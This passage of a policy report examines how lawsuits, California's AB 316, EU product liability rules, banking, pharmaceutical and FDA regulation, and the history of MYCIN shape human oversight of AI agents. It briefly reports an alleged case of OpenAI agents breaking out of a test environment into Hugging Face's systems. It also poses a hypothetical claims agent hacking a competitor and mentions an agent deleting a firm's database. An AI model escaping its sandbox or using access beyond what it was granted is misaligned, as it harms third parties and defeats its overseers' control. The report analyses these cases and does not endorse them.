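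In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley argue that it was the employers' agent, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Judge Rita Lin distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria, as a spreadsheet might, from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. On this reasoning, a vendor's legal risk grows as its product takes over more of the decision.

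The sums could also be far larger than in Moffatt's case. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants. A settlement of $100 each for a million people would cost $100 million. When an AI system makes the same error many times, small losses can add up to a claim large enough to be worth a lawyer's time.

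But nobody has won any money yet. A June 2026 decision on Workday's motion to dismiss let Mobley pursue the theory that the software relies on clues such as gaps in employment, which can reflect a disability, according to FMG Law. Lawyers at Duane Morris pointed out that the decision wasn't a ruling on the merits. Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect applicants from practices that are neutral on their face but harm older people more. The company cited two appeals courts that had ruled that way, HR Dive reports.

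Even if Mobley won, human approval wouldn't necessarily protect a vendor. Software that only ranks applicants could still discriminate if recruiters routinely follow the ranking. Workday would have a better argument that the employer made the decision if recruiters read every file and often disagreed with the software.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule, Civil Code section 1714.46 (enacted by AB 316), still lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was partly at fault.

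AB 316 prevents firms from using an AI system's autonomy as an excuse, a prohibition the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had won with that argument, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt. It also noted that injured people must still prove every element of their case. The law therefore doesn't add liability for autonomy, but it keeps firms from escaping liability by letting an agent act alone.

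A company may still be able to excuse itself by arguing that it couldn't have foreseen what its agent did. Suppose the insurance company's agent, while looking for a cheaper plumber, breaks into a competitor's booking system. The company can't say that the agent acted alone, but it can say that no reasonable insurer would have expected a claims agent to do this. The more freely an agent chooses its own methods, the more often its owner will be able to make that argument, though it should become less convincing as such incidents become better known.

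A lawsuit against OpenAI may test these limits. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit law group, sued on September 29 (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It alleges that OpenAI disabled its agents' cybersecurity guardrails and gave them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. The complaint cites the new California rule (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

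If the court accepts these claims, a company could face liability for removing limits from an agent. But the group wants an injunction to change how OpenAI develops its models, so a win might not set a dollar amount that other firms could plan for. OpenAI could also dispute the group's right to sue, because the plaintiff is the group rather than Hugging Face, and the harm it claims is that the incident forced it to divert staff and resources.

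### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has changed its law more than California has. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It covers products first put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. A company counts as the manufacturer if it sells an agent under its own brand, even if another company built it, or if it develops an agent for its own use.

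Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's design, its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning. The directive doesn't mention approval gates, but a judge could reasonably expect more safety from an agent that works unsupervised than from one that drafts letters for an employee. No court has yet decided this under the directive.

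The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. It wouldn't cover Moffatt's overpriced tickets or a job that an applicant lost because of biased software. Nor would it cover PocketOS's deleted booking records, because the company used them for business. Many of the errors that office agents are likely to make would cause losses like these, so the directive may add little to the cost of automating office work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase has warned customers that they will bear the losses if they give an agent their login details.

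The directive makes claims for the harm it does cover easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it will struggle without good records. These rules give companies a clearer incentive to make systems auditable than to limit their autonomy.

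EU countries have to write the directive into national law, and many were late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and twelve without. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

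The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. A leading center-right member replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, was enough.

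### What vendors' contracts do with the loss

Contracts usually make it hard for a firm that pays for an AI system's error to recover the money from the model's developer. Under its business terms of November 2023, for example, OpenAI provided the service "as is", with no promise of accuracy. The terms capped each side's total liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI agreed to indemnify customers, or cover their costs, if someone sued over infringement of intellectual property by the service. Customers had to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from their own applications.

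Suppose the insurance company paid $60,000 for a model in a year and lost $150,000 to overpaid claims. Under terms like these, it could recover at most $60,000, and probably nothing, because wrong answers don't breach a contract that doesn't promise accuracy. If a customer of the insurer sued OpenAI over the claims agent, the insurer might also have to pay OpenAI's costs. A large buyer may be able to negotiate better terms.

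These contracts leave the loss with the deploying firm, which weakens the developer's reason to fix faults that only it can fix. They also don't bind people who didn't sign them, and the EU directive stops companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. Companies can still use contracts to divide the cost among themselves.

Developers aren't sure their contracts will protect them. Anthropic warned investors in 2026 that agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, and that its contractual protections were uncertain, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, notes that the company was selling more to financial advisers at the same time. A prospectus is weak evidence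 of what a company fears, because it lists many risks partly to protect the company from investor lawsuits. In August, Anthropic had also stopped requiring approval of each action by default for many Claude Code users, so legal uncertainty evidently didn't lead it to keep that requirement.

### How many victims have to claim

Liability makes a firm install a gate only if enough injured people recover their losses. In the mold example, the insurer bears $500 of each $1,500 error and its customers bear the rest. Suppose customers recover a share *q* of their losses. Without a gate, the insurer expects to pay $5 + $10*q* per claim. With a gate, it pays $8 for review and $1 for its share of the errors the reviewer misses.

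If a court accepts the gate as reasonable care, the insurer owes customers nothing for the errors the gate misses, so the gate is cheaper whenever *q* is above 40%. Under strict liability, the insurer still owes $2*q* for those errors, and the threshold rises to 50%. Strict liability therefore compensates more people but, in this example, gives the insurer slightly less reason to install a gate.

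Either threshold looks high for losses of $1,000. Moffatt saved a screenshot, argued with the airline for months without a lawyer and waited until February 2024 for C$812. Most people would probably have given up. Some victims don't know they have a claim, because a quickly rejected applicant can't see whether a person or a machine made the decision.

Strangers may not be able to find out whose agent harmed them. Liability is therefore most likely to encourage limits on AI systems where the harm is serious and easy to trace to a firm, or where lawyers can combine many small claims. It does much less about scattered financial losses.

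### When a signature replaces a check

Liability can also reward the appearance of human control. A firm that expects a lawsuit may add an approver mainly to show a court a human signature. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes this danger. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest an automated system absorbs the blame for something she had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

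After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had a phone in the car and wasn't watching the road, so there was reason to blame her, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to watch a car that rarely required her to intervene. This was a criminal case, and claims for compensation follow different rules.

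A firm usually can't escape civil liability by blaming its own employee, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. A vendor has a better chance of shifting blame to another company by arguing that its customer's supervisor approved the mistake, and California's AB 316 leaves room for that argument. The EU directive mostly rules it out, because a manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't decrease when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm.

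Defenders of human approval argue that someone who may be sued has a good reason to check. This is plausible if that person can refuse to sign and can take as long as the work requires. Suppose a supervisor approves 96 claims a day, at five minutes each, and misses a fifth of the errors in a system that errs on 1% of claims. If she were personally liable for $1,500 per missed error, she would lose an average of $288 a day. She would slow down, demand much higher pay or quit, and in each case the firm would have to bear the real cost of checking.

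Most employees don't face that risk, because the claimant usually pursues the employer, which has more money. Licensed professionals such as doctors are more exposed. For other employees, the threat of liability has to come through the employer, whose own records can strengthen it. If the approval log shows that a supervisor spent two seconds on each claim, the injured customer's lawyer can use it to argue that the firm never took reasonable care.

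## Validation, record-keeping and explanation duties in regulated sectors

Courts usually deal with an AI system after it has done harm, but regulators can require tests, records and explanations beforehand. In banking, lending and medicine, few of these rules forbid autonomous agents, but most require evidence that is cheaper to produce for bounded systems. The main US guidance on banks' models now excludes agents from its scope.

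A rule can exclude a design, such as a model that keeps learning while in use. It can also require paperwork that any design can in principle supply, or leave each firm to decide what is good enough. Only an exclusion can keep a design out no matter how much a firm spends on compliance.

### How a bank validates a model

For 15 years, US regulators expected banks to test their models as described in *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance covered methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, such as a formula for the chance that a borrower will default. The regulators were concerned that a model could be wrong, or that people could use a sound model for something it wasn't built to do.

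Validation had three parts. People with no stake in the result assessed the model's design and the evidence behind it. The bank monitored the model in use, in case its customers or the market had changed. It also compared the model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 200 of 10,000 loans would default and 300 did, the bank had to find out why and might have to recalibrate the model. Banks were supposed to review every model at least once a year and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and its limits.

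Validation, record-keeping and explanation are much easier with a frozen model that gives repeatable output. Validators can run it on last year's loans, get the same answers the bank got, and know that next month's model will be the one they tested. An agent built on a language model may give different answers for the same loan file, and its vendor may replace the model every few months. If the agent also chooses its own steps, validators can't list them in advance.

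Suppose a bank wants to be 95% confident that its agent errs on fewer than 0.1% of loan files. The bank needs to test the agent on about 3,000 files, even if it makes no mistakes, because an agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would have a 5% chance of passing that test without an error (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). At five minutes per file, checking the results takes 250 hours. If the vendor changes the model six times a year and each change needs a full retest, checking takes 1,500 hours a year. That is reasonable for an agent that handles a million files a year. If the agent handles only 5,000, a person could check every file in about 420 hours, so a strict validation duty would push the bank toward having a person approve each one.

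When a bank couldn't validate a model properly, for instance because it lacked data, the Federal Reserve also recommended ways to make up for this. The bank could adjust the model's output, rely on other models as well, or restrict the model's use.

SR 11-7 never fitted agents well, though. Its definition of a model required quantitative output, so an agent that writes to customers arguably fell outside it. Under a footnote, banks were still expected to control such qualitative methods rigorously, but with no detail on how.

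### The gap that regulators left in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of both, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

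The new guidance is looser even for the models it covers. It drops the annual review and lets the schedule depend on the model. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, if it takes precautions such as limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticize a bank merely for not following it.

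The exclusion covers both bounded and autonomous systems, from a language model that summarizes loan files for staff to one that approves loans and releases the money. It also creates an odd incentive, because a bank that replaces a conventional loan-default model with a less predictable language model moves out of the guidance's scope and has fewer tests to pass.

Such a bank would still have to answer to its regulators. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect banks to use their existing risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover, and the agencies can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law. Two opinion pieces in *American Banker* discuss this gap. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks still have to manage the risks, and *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*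 asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for every agent in its critical processes. A bank with five agents in fixed jobs could probably look up the names in a list, but it would be harder if those agents could start others.

A gap like this could speed up the use of agents at banks that see no obstacle, or slow it down at cautious banks, which may wait because they have no accepted standard to point to if something goes wrong. Neither opinion piece shows which reaction is more common.

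State regulators were the first to start filling the gap. In September, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though many of the largest are national banks supervised by the OCC.

### What the OCC asks about agents

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued its own framework for examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence (SI)" for what most people call AI, including ordinary chatbots. The framework has sixteen components and an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers.

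The OCC suggests that a bank classify a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency people have given it, and how closely they oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication, so a simple rule-based program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also lists reversibility, explainability and the scope of the system's permissions as relevant factors.

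The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. A "human on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice can depend on the volume of work as well as the stakes. Suppose a bank's fraud agent blocks 5,000 cards a day. At five minutes per decision, approving each one would take 52 people working eight-hour shifts, and thieves could keep spending while each block awaited approval. A few people on the loop could instead stop the agent if the number of blocked cards suddenly jumped.

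Before deployment, a bank may record what a system is and isn't designed to do, who can start it, what data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person should review its work or suspend it. The OCC groups documentation and auditability with testing, vendor risk and internal audit as sources of evidence that controls keep working. If a bank caps an agent's payments at $2,500, a log of larger payments that the software blocked would be much better evidence than the written policy, and the log is easier to produce if the agent has only one way to pay.

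The framework sets conditions for autonomy but doesn't cap it. Uses with more serious consequences "may warrant greater restrictions on autonomy", but also stronger controls, more independent validation or better recovery plans. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards, so it can't prohibit a bank from letting an agent approve loans alone. Examiners can still ask how the bank knows that the agent works, which is easier to answer if the system has a short list of permitted actions.

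This approach has a precedent at the agency. In 2024 its acting head, Michael Hsu, compared AI with electronic trading, in which machines first supplied information to people, then assisted them, and finally carried out trades. He recommended clear controls between the stages, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). On that view, banks can move on to agents once they have suitable controls. (The OCC used AI to help prepare the 2026 framework, and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.)

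### Europe's draft ban in medicine factories

The clearest exclusion comes from medicines manufacturing. On July 7, 2025, the EU and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, published a draft Annex 22 to their guides on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines safely. Comments were due three months later (NSF, *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI*, 2025).

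The draft covers static models, whose parameters stay fixed during use. It keeps continuously learning models, generative AI and large language models out of critical uses but allows them in non-critical ones, as European Pharmaceutical Review explains. A use is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Scilife's example is a camera system that accepts or rejects each tablet.

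A language model can give different answers to the same question even when its parameters are frozen, so the draft also requires models to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. An inspector can then feed an image of a rejected tablet back into the system and check that it rejects the tablet again.

The draft excludes a type of model, regardless of how autonomously it operates. A camera system with a frozen model could reject thousands of tablets an hour without anyone approving each decision, while a factory couldn't use a language model in a critical process even if a pharmacist checked everything it wrote. A company that wants to automate more work could therefore comply by choosing a different type of model, and still keep people out of routine decisions.

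The ban is still only a proposal and may not last. The European Medicines Agency received about 1,300 comments on the draft (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents wanted controls based on a system's use and risks instead of a blanket ban on language models. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency began to reconsider the ban and scheduled a two-day workshop on the annex for the end of June 2026. It planned to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year, but Scilife, a software vendor, found no confirmed date for adoption.

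Lifting the ban might change little. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points to three other requirements in the draft that language models would struggle to meet:

- **Independent test data.** A manufacturer has to show that the model didn't see the test cases in training. It usually can't do this for a language model, because it doesn't know everything the developer trained the model on.
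- **Explanations.** The draft relies on techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to a result, such as which part of an image led to a rejection. A language model can write an explanation, but it may be a story produced after the fact.
- **Confidence thresholds.** A system should be able to leave a case undecided when its confidence is low. A language model's probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, which is different from how likely a statement is to be true.

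These are ordinary validation requirements, and a small camera model can meet all three. Together they could exclude language models from critical work without mentioning them. Unlike an outright ban, they would give developers a reason to solve the problems.

### Medical devices that change by plan

A manufacturer normally needs a new review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly changes an authorized medical device, including one that uses AI. A December 2022 law lets the manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application and then make the changes in the plan without another review.

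The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes each intended change, explains how it will develop and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow it to release a version retrained on images from a new brand of scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the new version finds fewer, the company has to keep the old one.

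The plan can cover updates that software installs automatically, without a person approving each one. But the manufacturer has to know in advance what will change, and the device must keep its intended use. The stroke software, for example, couldn't start recommending drugs. If an agent develops new methods as it runs, its maker would have trouble with the first part of the plan, because the maker couldn't describe the changes in advance. The rule therefore permits a good deal of automation, but only within set limits.

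### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender generally must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule for many lenders, stated that using an algorithm too complicated to explain doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons.

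A lender can get the reasons for a denial almost automatically from a traditional scorecard. Suppose the scorecard awards up to 70 points for low card balances, 60 for time in a job and 50 for payment history, and a loan requires 110 points. An applicant who gets 10, 40 and 35 scores 85. She lost 60 points on card balances, 20 on time in her job and 15 on payment history, so the lender can give her card balances as the main reason.

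An agent could write a more helpful letter, but the reasons in it might not be the ones that led to the refusal. If the letter cites high card balances, the lender can test that reason by lowering the balances in the file and running the agent again. If the agent still refuses the loan, the balances may not have been decisive. Because an agent's answers vary, the lender would need several runs for each reason. Even then, the agent might have relied on something nobody thought to change.

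A lender's duty to explain a refusal is the same whether a person or a machine decides. Loan officers can also give misleading reasons, and having a person sign a false explanation doesn't satisfy the duty. A lender could use an agent to collect pay slips, chase missing documents and write the letter, and a scorecard to make the decision. Nobody would have to approve each refusal. Any design can in principle produce the required paperwork, but the rule gives lenders a good reason to keep the decision in a simple, separate model.

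### What stockbrokers must keep

US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, must keep records of their orders and trades, and must keep business communications for at least three years. Since the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) amended its storage rule in 2022, a firm can keep electronic records in a form that nobody can alter, or in a system that records every change and can reconstruct the original. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, reminded firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

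Firms may find it easier to meet record-keeping rules with AI agents than with employees. From late 2021 to 2024, the SEC imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on financial firms over missing records, largely because employees had discussed business in text messages and apps that their firms didn't archive. A firm can configure an agent to send every message through an archived channel.

Agents still complicate record-keeping. If one agent sends another a request to compare two bonds, it is unclear whether their exchange is a business communication or part of a calculation. Some of the records may be stored on a vendor's servers. A log can also show that an agent sold a bond at 10:04 without showing why. A fixed workflow has fewer places where records can go missing, but an autonomous agent with a complete log would satisfy the storage rule as well as a drafting tool would.

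An SEC rule requires brokers with access to a market to have automatic checks that block orders above preset limits before they reach an exchange. The rule constrains trading software without requiring anyone to approve each trade. In 2013 Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule in its 2012 trading disaster.

### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In 2026, the EU postponed them from August 2 of that year to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The insurance company's household claims agent is probably not on the list, because the insurance entry covers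 only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both the provider and the deploying firm must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deploying firm to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

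These duties generally don't require human approval before each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a lending agent, a trained employee who watches the system and can overrule it may be enough.

Speed is a problem for this kind of oversight. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database took nine seconds, too little time for a stop button to help. If an agent acts that fast, its owner has to delay dangerous actions, make them reversible or require approval for them. A court or regulator could reasonably conclude that oversight without any of these safeguards isn't effective, but nobody will test that under the Act before the duties apply.

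The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, generally gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions the person has consented to and decisions needed for a contract, but the firm must then usually let the person ask for human review. In 2023 the EU's top court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass on the score.

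### Which designs get lighter treatment

The table places each rule by its effect on an autonomous agent built on a language model.

| Rule | Design feature that helps | What an autonomous agent makes hard | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011 to 2026) | Frozen model, repeatable output | Testing every version and path | Paperwork |
| SR 26-2 | None specified for generative AI | No specific test to meet | Gap |
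| OCC framework | Listed permissions, someone able to intervene | Showing that controls hold | Paperwork, not enforceable |
| Draft Annex 22 | Frozen, deterministic model | Repeating and explaining a result | Exclusion from critical uses |
| FDA change plans | Changes described in advance | Predicting its own changes | Exclusion of open-ended change |
| Credit-denial reasons | Separate scoring model | Giving the true reasons | Paperwork |
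| Broker-dealer records | Complete, protected log | Capturing exchanges between agents | Paperwork |
| AI Act logs and oversight | Automatic log, trained overseer | Stopping fast actions in time | Paperwork, with a gate for biometrics |

Validation and record-keeping duties are more expensive to meet with some AI designs than with others. If a bank has to retest an agent after every update, a frozen model may be cheaper, even though the rules allow both. But testing and logging costs grow slowly with the number of cases, while human approval adds a cost for every case. For large operations, these duties may therefore encourage the use of heavily tested agents that act without human approval.

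Some laws favor bounded AI more directly, by exempting it from the heavier duties. Under the AI Act, a system in one of the Act's listed fields may avoid high-risk status if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. A tool that sorts loan documents by type could qualify. A system that judges whether an applicant is creditworthy would not, even if a loan officer made the final decision, because the Act treats any system that profiles people in those fields as high-risk. A lender therefore gains more by narrowing the system's task than by adding a human approver.

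US law on medical software puts more weight on the human decision. Since 2016, it has exempted some software that advises clinicians from FDA regulation as a device, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and other conditions are met. Software that diagnoses and treats patients by itself can't qualify. But the exemption depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so it still applies even if clinicians accept every recommendation without reading the reasons.

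## Why medical expert systems stayed out of clinics

Doctors rarely used the early software that researchers built to advise them. The best-known example is MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. It matched specialists in a blind test but never came into routine use. One popular explanation is that nobody knew who would be liable if its advice harmed a patient. If that explanation is right, uncertainty about liability can keep a capable AI system out of use even when a person makes every decision.

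### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules its developers have drawn from human specialists. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) gives an example of MYCIN's roughly 500 rules: if a bacterium is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence, with a certainty of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

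MYCIN scored certainty from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Suppose a doctor was sure of the first two findings but only 0.8 certain that the bacterium was anaerobic. MYCIN took the lowest of the three values, 0.8, and multiplied it by the rule's own certainty of 0.6, which gave 0.48. If a second rule pointed to the same bacterium with a certainty of 0.4, MYCIN added 40% of the gap between 0.48 and 1, which raised the total to about 0.69.

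MYCIN was tightly bounded and unusually easy to audit. It worked backward from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium, by retrieving the rules that could reach that goal and checking their conditions. If a condition was unresolved, the program tried other rules that could resolve it, and if those failed, it prompted the doctor for the answer. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, or HOW to see what had led to an earlier conclusion.

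### What the evaluations found

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient actually received, and those of five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing that one came from a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student.

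MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, only two more than the best specialist, and all the ratings concerned the same ten patients. Because the test used written case summaries, it couldn't show whether doctors would use the program or whether patients would benefit. It did show that medical advice is hard to validate when experts disagree. The raters disagreed so often that nobody scored above 65%, so a regulator who required 90% agreement with experts would have rejected every specialist in the study as well as MYCIN.

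A program from Leeds, England, came closer to ordinary practice. It diagnosed acute abdominal pain using Bayes's theorem, which combines how common each disease is with how often it causes the patient's symptoms. In a 1971 trial, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had pain with no specific cause. Suppose a symptom occurs in 70% of the first group and 20% of the second. Appendicitis gets a weight of 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196 and nonspecific pain gets 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.098, so a patient with that symptom is twice as likely to have appendicitis as nonspecific pain.

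The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues ran that trial on 304 patients. They gave the computer what a mid-level hospital doctor had recorded on first seeing each patient, and they didn't show its diagnosis to the clinical team. The computer was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor on each case. Following the computer blindly would have led to six unnecessary operations, while the surgeons performed more than twenty.

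*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a much larger trial at eight British centers. It compared 4,075 patients seen before the program arrived with 12,662 seen afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but chance could easily explain the drop.

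More than half of the improvement in diagnosis may have come from a structured form for recording symptoms. Doctors' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, and reached 64.8% with the form and a computer. The computer's leading diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it, far below its score in Leeds. Adams and colleagues pointed out that the doctors in their trial were more junior. Doctors also skipped cases they thought obvious. Decades later, Epic's sepsis tool also did worse in new hospitals than in its first tests.

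By the 1990s, companies were selling programs that covered all of internal medicine. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had prepared from real patients. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts found relevant but hadn't considered. But most of the suggestions were irrelevant, so a doctor had to know which to ignore.

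Medical expert systems were less capable than one might expect from MYCIN's reputation. Their good results came from narrow areas of medicine, and hospitals would have had reason to be wary of the broader programs even without the risk of lawsuits.

### The case for liability

Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, asked about the legal status of programs that give medical advice. A court that treated such a program as a service, like a colleague's opinion, would apply negligence law, while one that treated it as a product might hold the developer strictly liable for defects. The programs had features of both. Legal writers of the period mostly expected ordinary malpractice rules to apply, but they thought courts would have to decide case by case because there were no accepted standards for such programs.

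Developers also couldn't be sure how the FDA would regulate their software. In 1987 the agency published a draft policy that would have exempted much medical software from active regulation if a competent person could intervene before the output affected anyone's health. A program like MYCIN, which only advised doctors, would probably have qualified. The FDA revised the draft in 1989 but never completed it, and withdrew it in 2005.

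A patient could sue a doctor for following a program's bad advice. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989) wrote in *Computers in medicine* that a doctor might also be liable for failing to use an accessible technology that would have made the patient safer. Liability could therefore have encouraged doctors to use a program once it had a good record.

Doctors didn't seem especially worried about the law. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 of them about programs that give medical advice. On a scale from −2 (likely) to 2 (unlikely), they rated serious legal and ethical problems 0.32 on average, slightly on the unlikely side. They thought higher costs and more government control were more likely. They most wanted a program to explain its advice, and they didn't insist that it never make a wrong diagnosis. But more than half had signed up for a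 course on medical computing, so they may have been more favorable to these programs than other doctors.

*Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), the closing chapter of a book about MYCIN by its developers, states that a doctor who doesn't understand the alternative causes and treatments may be negligent. It also cites professional pride as a reason for doctors to want explanations. On this account, liability made doctors want software they could question, and MYCIN already let them do so.

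### Half an hour at a terminal

The developers had more ordinary reasons for abandoning MYCIN. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of their book, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A doctor with five such patients a day would have spent at least two and a half hours on consultations, and phoning a specialist was easier.

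MYCIN also needed an expensive computer, covered only a few kinds of infection, and addressed a problem that most doctors didn't think they had. Its rules needed constant upkeep. The team stopped active work on the program in 1978, and over the next five years new antibiotics made its advice badly outdated. Two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford, and the remaining researchers preferred new problems in computer science to a hospital trial.

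Because that trial never took place, MYCIN never reached the point where a hospital's lawyers might have objected. The developers' account is good evidence that something else stopped the program first, but not that a faster version would have avoided legal trouble.

The group's next program, ONCOCIN, comes close to testing that. It helped doctors apply written treatment plans for cancer, and Stanford's oncology clinic began limited use of it in May 1981. Its users faced much the same malpractice law as MYCIN's would have. But a session took only five to seven minutes and replaced a form that doctors would otherwise have filled in by hand. They could also change the treatment it recommended. The comparison isn't perfect, because a doctor who follows an accepted written plan is easier to defend in court.

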